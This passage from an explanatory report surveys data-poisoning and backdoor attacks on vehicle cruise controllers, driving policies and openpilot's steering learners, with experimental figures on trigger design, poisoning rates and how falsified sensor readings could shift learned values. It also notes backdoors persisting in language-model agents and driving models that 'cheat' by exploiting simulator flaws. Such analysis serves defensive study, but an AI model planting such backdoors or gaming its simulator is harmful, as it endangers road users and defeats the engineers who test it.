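This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best immediate gain and never accepts a temporary loss. To excite a resonance, the cars have to move apart for part of each cycle before they come together harder, and Acero rejects the commands that let them move apart. The published version may have made resonance even harder to excite, because once a command has lowered the time to collision, Acero draws its next candidates from commands that move the attacker in a similar direction relative to the victim, while a resonance requires the attacker to keep reversing that direction.

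The result shows that one greedy search missed the flaw. Burbano and colleagues don't report running Acero on the clean controllers, so it is unclear whether the poisoning contributed to the single crash.

Two of BADControl's authors had already helped to develop a less greedy method. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues judge a whole manoeuvre by its outcome, so their search can keep one that opens the gap before closing it. Many of the successful manoeuvres they found begin this way, with the attacker accelerating away and then braking hard. They also point out that two numbers, frequency and amplitude, are enough to describe a sinusoidal manoeuvre in a search. Trying a few dozen combinations would directly test for a backdoor like BADControl's and would probably take much less than 15 hours.

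### Would a frequency-response check reveal it?

Engineers can also measure the frequency response itself, without making anything crash. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, in *Data-driven Analysis for Disturbance Amplification in Car-following Behavior of Automated Vehicles*, developed a way to do this from recorded speeds, even when the maker keeps the controller secret. They treat each car's speed as a sum of waves and estimate the amplification at each frequency as

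$$\hat{G}(\omega) = \frac{R_{lf}(\omega)}{R_{ll}(\omega)}$$

R_ll measures how much the leading car's speed varies at frequency ω, and R_lf measures how much of that variation the leader's and follower's speeds share. Averaging over many overlapping stretches of driving reduces the effect of noise. The measurement works only if the leader varies its speed at the relevant frequencies.

In a line of cars, a disturbance dies out if this amplification never exceeds 1, a property called string stability. It isn't a convenient pass mark, because ordinary cars don't meet it. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) tested seven models from two makes, all on sale in 2018, and found that none was string stable. When Zhou and colleagues applied their method to about 2.6 hours of track driving by other production cars, every follower amplified some slow speed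 changes, by a factor of nearly 1.5 in the worst case. In a second set of recordings, amplification reached 2.5 while the leading car slowed down.

The poisoned cruise controllers in BADControl had peaks of 1.5 for the PID and 5.2 for the LQR. The LQR's peak would be unusual among those production cars, but the PID's would not, even though the PID controller crashed in every run with harder manoeuvres. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues compare the speeds of two cars, while the BADControl figure may be for a different pair of signals.

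A manufacturer can compare the car's response with the one it designed and with that of the previous version, measured on the same track. Both are better standards than the average car on the market. A peak absent from both would need an explanation. Engineers have to measure the response on the car, because a response calculated from a model fitted to the poisoned records may not show the peak.

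Traffic might expose the flaw before any test does. The trigger in the simulated LQR run had a cycle of about 11 seconds, and stop-and-go traffic also contains slow oscillations. In the 2021 journal version of the seven-car test, a speed disturbance of 6 mph grew to 25 mph as it travelled along a line of identical cars, until the last car's cruise control disengaged. Traffic could therefore strongly disturb a poisoned car at the end of such a line without any attacker present. If a whole fleet had the flaw, near misses would appear in its records.

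Engineers might still misread the effects of poisoning. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe a recent cruise controller that oscillated slowly around its set point, with no suggestion of an attack. An engineer who saw the same oscillation in a poisoned car would have good reason to suspect poor tuning first. Retuning the controller on the same poisoned records could bring the flaw back.

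### From one altered batch to a slow attack

In BADControl, the attacker poisons the data in a single offline step, using the whole record, knowledge of the tuning method and a model of the vehicle to decide which entries to change. The search took less than ten seconds for the LQR controllers, so computing power is no obstacle. The hard part is getting the model, the tuning settings and write access to the data. An attacker could buy the same car and measure how it moves, but the settings and records belong to the manufacturer.

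Spreading the alterations over a long recording campaign would be difficult, because BADControl selects the entries with the most influence, and an entry's influence depends on the rest of the batch. An attacker who had to alter each record before the later ones existed would have to guess which entries to change. The experiments don't show how much of the attack's effect would remain in that case.

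The attack would be harder on an adaptive controller because clean data would keep pulling the gains back, and the car would have to drive well enough at each intermediate setting to avoid attention. But the early stages could have little noticeable effect, as they did for the one-state car, which would help the attacker. In the cruise-control example, cutting k_v from 1 to 0.5 raises the amplification only from 1.1 to 1.4, while the smaller cut from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 2.7 to 5.1. No one has tested this on a controller that keeps learning.

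Burbano and colleagues also did not test whether a detector would notice the altered records. They limited the size of each change, but *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* warns that such a limit doesn't generally guarantee that an attack will go undetected. Burbano and colleagues propose two defences that act during tuning, but leave anomaly detection in the moving car to future work.

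The paper doesn't mention automatic emergency braking either. Many cars have a separate system that brakes when a collision is imminent, whatever the cruise controller is doing. In the run described above, the victim hit the car ahead at a relative speed of 19 km/h, and an emergency system that reacted even a second earlier could have prevented the crash or made it much milder. A 100% crash rate for the cruise controller alone therefore probably overstates the rate for a complete car.

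## Experiments with poisoned driving policies

A cruise or lane-keeping controller follows targets from other software, which decides when to brake, turn or overtake. Engineers often train a neural network to make these decisions. The network is a policy, like the ones that controlled Hong's walking robots. In end-to-end driving, a single policy turns sensor readings directly into steering and pedal commands.

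### How a policy learns, and what an attacker can alter

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record an expert's driving as pairs of situations and actions, then train the network to predict the action from the situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a numerical reward at each step, which might go up for progress and down for a crash. The policy can gather experience by driving, usually in a simulator (online learning), or learn from a fixed set of recorded situations, actions and rewards (offline learning).

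An attacker can falsify any of these ingredients. The crudest method is to pair a situation with the wrong action. A false pattern is harder to notice when the recorded actions are correct, as with the billboards beside the traffic lights.

An attacker can also poison a policy through the simulator used to train it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a simulator that behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the policy then fails to choose the attacker's action, the simulator replaces the policy's chosen actions with random ones. The policy learns to respond to the trigger with the attacker's action because this keeps its later choices from being replaced. The simulator still calculates rewards by the normal rules, so checking them does not reveal the attack.

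Some systems predict a video of the next few seconds and plan from it. In *BadDreamer* (2026), the attacker altered a small share of the clips used to train the video predictor, so that a delivery rider in yellow appeared in the early frames and was missing from the later ones. The attacker did not change any recorded driving actions. When the trained system encountered such a rider, it predicted a clear road and the planner failed to steer around the rider.

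### Why one wrong action can be enough

Expert drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. A cloned policy that makes one mistake may enter a situation that was not in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers. Over H steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

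$$\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this gives about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers immediately. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid this quadratic growth in H in the worst case.

That result covers discrete choices, but steering and throttle are continuous. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the machine is stable and the expert drives smoothly. The proof uses two machines that fit the expert's recordings equally well. A policy that imitates the recordings closely will destabilise one of the machines. The one-state car had a similar ambiguity, because records made with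 a single fixed gain fitted two different cars.

The exponential result applies to smooth policies that learn only from expert recordings and use at most simple randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that errors stay limited if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. An insider who chose the records, like the one in *Amnesia*, might therefore make a policy fragile by leaving out recoveries from mistakes, though none of these studies tested this.

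Compounding errors make a backdoor more dangerous because the trigger need not last long. A brief wrong action may be enough to put the car in a situation it cannot handle.

### A red square in a racing game

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Car Racing, a simple top-down video game. The policy receives a 96-by-96-pixel image and chooses between accelerating ("gas"), braking, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. The expert it learned to imitate was also a trained program.

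The attacker adds a red square, three pixels wide, to the corner of some of the images in which the expert accelerated, and leaves every recorded action correct. Images in which the expert accelerated make up about 46% of the dataset, so altering 5% of them changes 2.31% of all the data.

| Gas images altered | Share of all data | Response to the red square | Driving without the square |
|---|---|---|---|
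| None | 0% | Gas about 31% of the time | Normal |
| 5% | 2.3% | Gas about 96% of the time | Normal |
| 70–80% | 32–37% | Gas nearly always | Begins to worsen |
| 100% | 46% | Gas nearly always | Collapses |

The attacker gains almost complete control of the policy long before its driving gets noticeably worse. At 5% poisoning, the average score was 839, compared with 841 for a clean policy, so an engineer who tested only how the policy drove would have no reason for concern.

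Kalra and colleagues attribute the collapse at high levels to unstable training. A simpler possible explanation is that if every gas image contains the square, the policy can learn to accelerate only when the square is present, and would then hardly move on a normal track.

Less visible triggers needed more altered images. A patch of faint random noise achieved 80% control with 5% of gas images altered, and nearly full control with 20% to 25%, or about 9% to 12% of the whole dataset. A slight shift in colour needed a similar amount. Making the square larger than about five pixels wide gave no further benefit.

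The timing of the trigger mattered far more than its size. The policy poisoned with the red square averaged 833 points when the square was never shown and 795 when the attacker showed it at 100 random moments. The average fell to −4,732 when the attacker instead chose 100 moments when the policy was almost certain of some action other than gas, such as turning in a sharp bend. The standard error was 1,179 over 100 runs, so the scores varied enormously and a minority of disastrous runs probably dominated the average. With the noise patch, well-timed triggers lowered the score from 858 to 577.

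To time the trigger this way, the attacker must read the policy's output probabilities and edit its camera images while it drives. Someone with that much access to a car could probably cause a crash without a backdoor. A physical roadside object would be a more practical trigger, but the study did not test one.

### Other cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a trigger that needs no access to the victim's cameras. The policy misbehaves when nearby cars move in one of three patterns. In the first, two cars pass the victim at the same moment, one on each side. In the second, one car passes while another overtakes. In the third, one car brakes suddenly while another overtakes.

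The attacker describes each pattern in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this car enters this area between these two times". A program scores how well simulated traffic fits the description and changes the cars' starting positions and speeds until the score is positive. The attacker then adds the resulting recordings to the training data, replaces the victim's recorded actions with a sudden left turn or hard braking, and assigns those actions a high reward.

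A policy trained on these recordings alone also reacted to similar but harmless traffic, such as a single passing car. The attacker added an equal number of recordings of this near-miss traffic, with correct actions. This cut the failure rate in near-miss traffic from 78–100% to at most 13%. If the stated poisoning rate excludes these extra recordings, it counts only about half the data the attacker supplied.

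The tests used the driving simulator MetaDrive. The policy received 259 numbers describing the car, its route and the distances to nearby objects, and controlled steering and throttle. A run counted as a violation if the car failed to reach its destination safely. The table gives the violation rates over 100 runs per condition for a policy trained with COptiDICE, an offline learning method, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attacker's chosen action was a left turn, and the ranges cover the three patterns.

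| Task | Clean policy | Poisoned policy, no trigger | Poisoned policy, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

The simplest pattern, with a car passing on each side, caused a violation in every run. The pattern with sudden braking was the least reliable. On the easy task, the violation rate without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. On the hard task, violations without the trigger rose from 18% to as much as 33%, more than chance would normally produce in 100 runs.

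Chen and colleagues describe the attack as successful with all three learning methods they compared, but the trigger did not raise the failure rate of behavioural cloning on the hard task. That policy failed in 31% of runs with the trigger and 35% without it, although the trigger did make it stray further from its normal path. They also do not report how a clean policy performed with the attacker's cars around it, though the low failure rate in near-miss traffic is some evidence that the backdoor, rather than the crowding, caused the crashes.

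On the hard task, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40% made violations more frequent when the trigger was present and driving worse when it was absent. The results are given only as plotted trends for two learning methods. The comparison included no rate below 10%, so it does not show how little poisoned data a slow attacker would need.

Removing dangerous trajectories from the training data did not stop the attack. One method learned only from trajectories with low safety costs, but the poisoned trajectories were short and also had low safety costs, so they passed the filter.

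In recordings of American roads, Chen and colleagues found that the trigger, two cars passing simultaneously, occurred in about 0.13% of passes. They present this rarity as evidence that the backdoor would stay hidden, which is plausible for a single car. But if 1,000 cars with the same policy were each passed 20 times a day, the trigger would occur about 26 times a day across the fleet. The researchers also tried and failed to make the policy respond only at a particular speed. It reacted at any speed from 25 to 80 mph, so accidental activations would be hard to avoid.

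### When false rewards work

An attacker who can alter only the rewards will not always succeed. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) determined exactly when such an attack can succeed with little change to the rewards in linear Markov decision processes. In these problems, the reward for each action and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of known features.

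Their attacker watches a policy learn online and changes the rewards as they arrive, in order to make it adopt a target policy. An attack is cheap if the sum of all the changes grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. This is possible if and only if there are false rewards that meet three conditions:

- The reward for every action the target policy takes stays the same.
- In every situation the target policy reaches, its action has a higher long-term value than any alternative, by a fixed margin.
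- The false rewards are weighted sums of the same features, with weights below a set limit.

The attacker then intervenes only when the learner departs from the target policy. Those departures appear to be mistakes, so the learner makes fewer of them as training continues.

The third condition can block an attack. Suppose, for example, that a policy chooses between gentle, medium and hard braking, with evenly spaced forces, and the learner assumes that reward changes linearly with force. The true rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An attacker who wants gentle braking can leave its reward at 0.2 and report 0.1 for medium and 0 for hard. An attacker who wants medium braking cannot succeed with little tampering, because a straight line is never highest in the middle. If the learner estimated the three rewards separately, the attacker could make medium braking look best by leaving its reward at 0.5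 and reporting 0 for the other two.

A problem that fails the test may still be vulnerable to some attacks. The proof shows only that one standard learning algorithm resists all attacks that make a small total change to the rewards. Other algorithms might not resist these attacks, and an attacker who could keep changing rewards by the same amount throughout training might also succeed.

The experiments used a pendulum, a running robot and a car that has to swing its way up a hill. A neural network first learned features that made each task approximately linear. The test was correct in 97% to 100% of cases where it predicted that the attack would succeed, and in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted that the attack would fail. The learned features differed between runs, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. A vehicle maker could therefore use the test to check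 one set of learned features, but not to declare a driving task safe.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack that does not require knowing the environment in advance. Under certain conditions, the total change the attacker makes grows no faster than about the three-quarter power of the number of episodes. If training lasts 10,000 times longer, the bound on the total rises 1,000-fold, so the bound on the average change per episode falls to a tenth. This is close to the reverse of gradual poisoning, since the attacker intervenes most at the start and less as the policy adopts the behavior the attacker wants.

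*SleeperNets* (2024) reports a similar decline for a backdoor. Its attacker stops altering the training data while the trigger works every time and resumes when it fails. In the video game Breakout, the poisoned share fell to 0.001%. On Highway Merge, a simulated driving task, the share was not clearly lower than in rival attacks. An attacker who could watch a fleet's training this closely might need very little false data to maintain a backdoor, but someone who controlled only a few cars would not know when to stop poisoning the data.

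### A backdoor in one configuration

A car's computer may need a large, accurate network in a storm and a smaller, faster one on a clear motorway. A SuperNet contains many overlapping networks that share parameters, and the car's software switches between them as conditions change. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed how to confine a backdoor mainly to one of these networks.

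The networks in these experiments classified photographs of German traffic signs and the small everyday images of CIFAR-10. The experiments did not test any driving. The attacker added a coloured square to 10% of the training images and gave those images a false label.

Because the networks share parameters, ordinary poisoning of this kind spread to all of them. VillainNet therefore changes the training procedure. At each step, the target network and a randomly chosen other network process the same marked images, and training reduces

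$$\delta\,L_{\text{true}} + 3\,L_{\text{false}}$$

Here L_false is the target network's error measured against the attacker's label, and L_true is the other network's error measured against the correct label. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how different the two networks are. Networks unlike the target therefore learn to ignore the square, while similar ones may keep part of the backdoor.

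The reported success rate of about 99% means that the target network gave the attacker's label to about 99% of marked images. That rate is typical of the CIFAR-10 results, which ranged from 93.6% to 99.9%. On traffic signs, the rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.6%, depending on which network the attacker targeted. The other networks tested on signs gave the attacker's label in less than 7% of cases, except for one network, which did so in 17%. Accuracy on unmarked signs stayed at about 94% to 96%.

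The 66-fold figure refers to how many networks a defender would have to check. Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 networks at random from each poisoned SuperNet and counted those that responded to the square unusually often. If 20 did, a defender choosing at random would need to test 50 on average to find one. Across twelve versions of the attack, this number ranged from 15 to 250, with a mean of 66, compared with one for ordinary poisoning. Half of the versions needed about 30 or fewer.

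The figure is an average, so a defender would need about three times as many tests for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. The figure also assumes that a detector would recognise every network counted as unusual. In the version that needed 250 tests, a real detector might miss even the most affected of the 1,000 networks, which gave the attacker's label only 11% of the time.

A manufacturer, however, could test the networks the car will use instead of choosing at random. A SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ networks, but the car's software determines which ones run. If the software switches between twenty configurations, engineers can test all twenty, including the one for storms. The testing burden is high mainly for a buyer who does not know which configurations the car will use.

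The attack requires control of the training code, for instance through a malicious insider or a poisoned model that the manufacturer downloads. False readings from a fleet could not do this alone. The attack still matters for adaptive cars because a test in one set of conditions may not use the network that contains the flaw.

### From a fixed dataset to repeated retraining

Kalra's and Chen's teams each poisoned a complete dataset before training. Whether their results apply to a fleet depends partly on how the manufacturer retrains.

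Suppose a company trains a new policy from scratch each month on its whole archive. The order in which the records arrived then makes no difference, so an attacker who contributes a poisoned 2.3% of each month's images produces the same archive as one who inserts them all at once. The findings on behavioural cloning should carry over to this case, including the normal scores when the trigger is absent. They do not show how the backdoor strengthens as the poisoned share rises from zero, so it is unclear whether an early version would give engineers any warning.

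A poisoned share this small would barely change the braking estimator, which averages true and false readings together. A policy can instead drive normally most of the time and behave as the poisoned data taught it only when the trigger appears, so clean data does not offset the backdoor the way it offsets false readings in the estimator.

Extra clean data may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that some poisoned examples had little effect on a language model alone, but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The model seems to learn from the contrast that the trigger is what matters. The near-miss recordings in Chen's experiment served a similar purpose. No one has tested whether a fleet's ordinary driving data could have the same effect by accident.

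A manufacturer might instead keep the old policy and continue training it on new data. Clean updates could then weaken a backdoor, though perhaps not remove it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studied language models that carry out tasks. Clean training cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in another. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 81% and 74% of the time. Driving policies may behave differently because their inputs and training methods are different.

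None of these studies tested a slow shift without a trigger, the closest counterpart to poisoning a braking estimate. If 5% of demonstrations showed a driver braking one second late, a policy that learned the average would brake 0.05 seconds late. At 20 m/s, the car would travel one metre further before braking. The limits for simple averages would roughly apply, unless the delay led the car into situations where its errors compounded.

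Experiments on fixed datasets also don't show how a policy's driving affects later training. If a fleet's driving is added to the training data, a poisoned policy's sudden turns could become demonstrations for the next policy, or engineers could notice the near misses and remove them. Chen and colleagues state that poisoning has equivalent effects on offline and online learning, but they tested only offline learning, where the policy's actions never change the data it learns from.

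## What vehicles in use learn from, and the record of attacks

Some vehicles on public roads already keep learning while they drive, though they mostly adjust a few numbers. The easiest example to check is openpilot, one of the open-source driving systems that Song and colleagues attacked. It runs on a windscreen-mounted device sold by the company comma, steers the car, and supports more than 300 car models. Anyone can read its code to see which values change, from what data and within what limits. Carmakers usually keep their controllers secret, so it is hard to verify a claim that a car "learns".

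### Steering values that change during a drive

openpilot runs three small learners alongside its driving model. The first estimates the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the road wheels), the stiffness of the tyres, and the steering offset, which is the angle the sensor shows when the car is going straight. From the speed and the steering angle, it calculates how fast the car should be turning. It then compares this with the measured turning rate and adjusts its estimates. In the older version of the code published as *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, it learns only above a minimum speed and with the steering wheel within 45 degrees of centre.

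The second learner estimates F, the sideways acceleration that one unit of steering torque produces. To get a sideways acceleration a, the controller starts with a torque of

$$\tau = \frac{a}{F}$$

It then allows for steering friction, which this learner also estimates, and feedback corrects the remaining error. At first, comma used one value of F for all cars of the same model. According to its release note *openpilot 0.9.0*, F also depends on tyre wear, tyre pressure and road quality, so each car now learns its own value.

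The table shows the limits in older versions of the code.

| Learned value | Permitted range | Kept for the next drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering ratio | Half to twice the standard value | Yes |
| Tyre stiffness | 0.2 to 5 times the standard value | No |
| Steering offset | Up to a fixed maximum angle | Yes |
| F | Within 30% of the value for the car model | Yes |
| Steering friction | Within 50% of the value for the car model | Yes |

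The stiffness estimate resets on every drive because wet roads lower it. According to a comment in the code, without the reset the value would be too low on the next drive, and the software can't detect this. The reset would also erase a poisoned estimate. Another limit stops the steering offset from changing faster than 20 degrees per second, which guards against sudden jumps but wouldn't hinder a gradual attack.

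The third learner estimates the delay between a steering command and the car's response. comma introduced it in *openpilot 0.9.9* in "shadow mode", where the software calculated the value but did not use it. After examining results from users' cars, comma began using the learned value in *openpilot 0.10*, in August 2025. The second learner uses this delay to match each torque command with the acceleration it caused, so false data that shifted the delay could distort F too, even if every torque and acceleration reading was accurate.

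### How quickly these values move

The learner for F uses a reading only if the car is travelling faster than 15 m/s, the sideways acceleration is at most 1 m/s², and openpilot has steered for the past two seconds without the driver intervening. It sorts the readings into eight ranges of torque and keeps at most 1,500 in each, so readings from a long bend in one direction cannot displace all the others.

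Readings arrive 20 times a second. The learner needs 4,000 of them before it adjusts the value, which takes at least three minutes and 20 seconds. It could replace all 12,000 in ten minutes, but in practice it would take longer because gentle motorway curves rarely fill the outer ranges. The software then smooths the result, with a time constant that rises to about 20 minutes. An attacker who controlled the readings could probably move F most of the way to a false value in an hour or two of suitable driving.

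So an attacker would not need months to change this value. The damage would also fade after an hour or two of clean driving. Switching off the car would not remove it, because the device stores the readings as well as the result. At the limits of the permitted range, the initial steering torque would be 23% too weak or 43% too strong.

The first learner saves its estimates but not how certain it is of them. At the start of the next drive, it therefore gives a false steering ratio built up over many drives no more weight than one it learned yesterday.

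### Getting false readings into the car

For each reading, the learner for F calculates the sideways acceleration as

$$a = v\,\omega - g\sin\phi$$

where v is the speed, ω the turning rate, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the sideways tilt of the road. On a level road, a speed reading that is 10% too high makes F appear 10% too high, and the initial steering torque is then about 9% too weak. Worn tyres have a similar but much smaller effect, because a smaller wheel turns more often per kilometre and makes the car seem faster than it is.

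The speed comes from the car's internal network, so an attacker would need access to the car, for example through a device plugged into its diagnostic port. Attackers without such access have fewer options. openpilot's motion estimate once used GPS, so an attacker might have been able to shift the learned values by transmitting fake GPS signals. comma later removed GPS because erratic readings had occasionally made the estimate worse. This also prevented that attack, although comma did not present the change as a defence.

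Autoware, another open-source driving system, can also learn a steering offset. Autoware Foundation's *Steer Offset Estimator* describes software that estimates it in real time for the steering controller, using a model that relates the turning rate to the angle δ of the front wheels. The standard form of this model is

$$\omega = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

where L is the distance between the front and rear axles. Suppose L is 2.8 metres and the car is travelling at 25 m/s. A false turning rate of 0.9 degrees per second then looks like an offset of 0.1 degrees at the wheels. A controller that corrected for this offset would steer the car almost 80 centimetres sideways in two seconds if nothing else intervened. To be convincing at other speeds, the false turning rate would have to rise and fall in proportion to the speed, so a constant error in the motion sensor would not be enough.

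Such software is weak evidence about what ordinary cars do. NVIDIA's *Steering Calibration Sample* also demonstrates how to estimate a steering offset, but NVIDIA labels it for test and development only. Promotional language is even weaker evidence. FrogPilot's *September 27th, 2025 Update* (2025), the release note for a modified version of openpilot, advertises a speed controller for bends that "automatically learns from your driving behavior". That phrase could describe anything from a running average to a neural network, and the note gives no limits on the learning.

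### Driving models trained on fleet data

comma trains openpilot's driving model centrally and sends it to users as part of a software release. *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, describes a two-step process. comma first trains a large network, called a world model, to predict driving video, using 2.5 million minutes of recordings. Users' cars supply the recordings, and nobody labels them. A much smaller network then learns to drive inside the simulation that the world model generates, copying the actions that the world model suggests.

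For a false pattern in the recordings to reach the driving model, the world model would have to learn it and then reproduce it often enough for the driving model to learn it too. *BadDreamer* showed that poisoned clips can corrupt a video predictor, but its planner used the predictions directly while driving. No published experiment has tested whether a backdoor carries over to a driving model trained on a world model's output.

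Driving models have picked up unintended patterns even in legitimate training. comma found that models trained in its earlier, hand-coded simulators learned to "cheat" by exploiting flaws in the simulated images. To stop this, engineers had to improve the simulator or restrict how much information the model could use. comma expects the problem to disappear when the simulator is a larger network than the driving model, but a larger simulator would not remove a false pattern already in the recordings.

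In the racing-game experiment by Kalra and colleagues, poisoning 2.3% of the images gave the attacker almost complete control. The same share of the 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) would be about 960 hours, which three cars could record in a year by driving for an hour a day. But comma had about 20,000 users in mid-2025, who would record 42,000 hours in about two days if each drove for an hour a day, so comma can choose from far more video than it needs. If it chose at random, the attacker would need about 460 of the 20,000 cars to reach 2.3%. A selection rule that favoured rare events would help an attacker who staged such events.

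The attacker doesn't need to own the cars. A billboard beside a busy road, like the one in the traffic-light experiment by Patel and colleagues, would appear in many users' recordings. Approved modified versions of openpilot can also send data to comma. Hundreds of users of sunnypilot, the first approved version, have contributed recordings, so a developer who controlled such a version could alter data from many cars at once.

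Before release, comma tests its models on recorded drives and in simulation. The tests for version 0.10 included 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car at various speeds. For version 0.11, comma gave the new model to users of its nightly test version in January 2026 and tracked how often they chose to let it control their speed. These checks should catch a model that drives badly in general, but a model with a backdoor could pass all of them. The release notes describe no search for deliberately false data.

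### One car or a whole fleet

The table lists who could falsify the data in each documented system. The entries are inferences from how the systems work, since nobody has reported such an attack on any of them.

| System | Who could falsify the data | Where the effect would appear |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot's steering learners | Someone with access to the car, or a sensor supplier | One car, or every car with the supplier's faulty part |
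| Autoware's steering offset | Someone with access to the vehicle, or a sensor supplier | One vehicle, or every vehicle with the faulty part |
| Baidu's brake and throttle table | Someone with access to the vehicle or its software | One vehicle, unless the attacker alters a table that several share |
| openpilot's driving model | Users, developers of modified versions, comma's staff, or someone who controls roadside objects | Every device that installs the release |

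Learning in one car and learning across a fleet are less separate than they appear in the table. openpilot limits F to a range centred on a value for the car model, and comma originally calculated those values from data collected by its users' cars. If an attacker poisoned enough of that data, the range would shift for every car of that model. The correct F, once a car had learned it, might then fall outside the range, in which case the software would replace it with the nearest permitted value.

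### No known incident, and what that is worth

In 2024, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no poisoning attack on an autonomous vehicle reported in the media or in earlier research. It rates the evidence for each kind of attack on a four-level scale, from a flaw in an algorithm on a task unrelated to driving (level I) to an exploit on a car in traffic (level IV). Five of its six poisoning entries reached level II, meaning researchers had poisoned software of a kind that cars might use. The sixth, a backdoor in lane detection, reached level III because researchers tested it on a small vehicle.

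Later research has added demonstrations. The robot tests by Burbano and colleagues would reach level III at most, because the experimenters installed the flawed controller themselves. Gupta and Passerone include data poisoning in a list of eight possible ways to attack a vehicle's vision system, but the list is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

The more likely victims are to recognise an attack, the more reassuring it is that none has been reported. If people recognised and reported half of all attacks, five attacks would have a 97% chance of producing at least one report, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that attacks are very rare. If they recognised and reported only one attack in a hundred, it would take about 345 attacks to reach the same probability. Nobody knows the true rate, but there are reasons to think it is low for slow poisoning.

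The symptoms of poisoning can have innocent explanations. Misaligned wheels and badly mounted steering sensors are common in cars that run openpilot, and the steering-offset learner exists to correct for them. A mechanic who found a car pulling to one side would check the wheels first. Faults in centrally trained models can have innocent causes too. Earlier openpilot models did not reliably keep a reasonable speed on motorways, which comma traced to the limits of its old simulator. If a poisoned model had shown the same fault, engineers would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

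Crash investigators might not find the cause either. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* notes that police often stop once they have recorded the scene, the damage and any traffic violations. A deeper investigation may need the manufacturer's help to extract and interpret the car's data. Even then, investigators would have to ask what the car had learned in the weeks before the crash. openpilot's steering learner saves its values once a minute and keeps only the latest for the next drive. Detailed driving logs may preserve the earlier values, and openpilot uploads logs unless the owner turns this off. comma used data from many cars to check its delay learner, and a similar comparison could reveal one car whose values had drifted from the rest.

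Another, simpler explanation for the lack of known attacks is that few people have had a reason to try one. According to the 2024 review, conventional security flaws seem to be more common in practice than attacks on AI. Anyone who can alter a car's internal messages for weeks can probably cause harm more directly. Poisoning makes most sense for an attacker who can reach the training data but not the cars, or who wants a crash to look like an accident.

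### What the rules require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for many countries. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity risks before an authority approves a new type of vehicle. Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them for attacks, be able to analyse attacks from vehicle data, and report to the authority at least once a year.

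The regulation does not mention machine learning or training data, but its list of threats includes many steps a poisoner might take, such as misusing the manufacturer's servers as an insider, falsifying a vehicle's recorded speed or brake settings, and misleading a gearbox sensor with a magnet. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that a UN workshop concluded the list should not become a checklist, so a manufacturer that trains on fleet data could not ignore poisoning just because the list omits it.

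Most of the countermeasures the regulation prescribes guard against unauthorized access. Vehicles must verify that messages are authentic, and manufacturers must control who can change data. The regulation also suggests comparing different sources to catch manipulated sensor data. None of these measures would stop a driver from misleading a learning car by braking in a contrived rhythm in front of it.

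Responsibility for the risks posed by outside companies is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) lists a British proposal to cover risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. Regulation 155 makes manufacturers manage the risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer. The proposal is mainly about attackers who send commands through an operator's systems. An operator that sends recordings back for training would raise a similar problem.

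UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a manufacturer must protect updates from tampering and be able to prove which software version runs on which vehicle type and whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. UL's *software update management systems according unece r156* adds that a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails. The UNECE forum has since adopted a first series of amendments, by 42 votes to none according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

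These rules suit central retraining better than learning inside the car. A new driving model arrives as an identifiable version, which the manufacturer can trace and replace. But secure delivery does not protect against a model that learned from poisoned data, since the vehicle would receive the flawed model just as the manufacturer sent it. A steering value that changes during a drive does not arrive in an update, so the version number would probably stay the same while the car's behaviour changed. An authority that tests a new car tests its starting values, before driving has changed them.

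In June 2026, the same forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring of performance on the road, and vehicles that record safety-relevant data. Such records could help reveal a slow decline in performance. The rules do not cover assisted systems such as openpilot or ordinary cruise control, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. An official quoted there expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, though WAM reported that they would take effect about a month after adoption.

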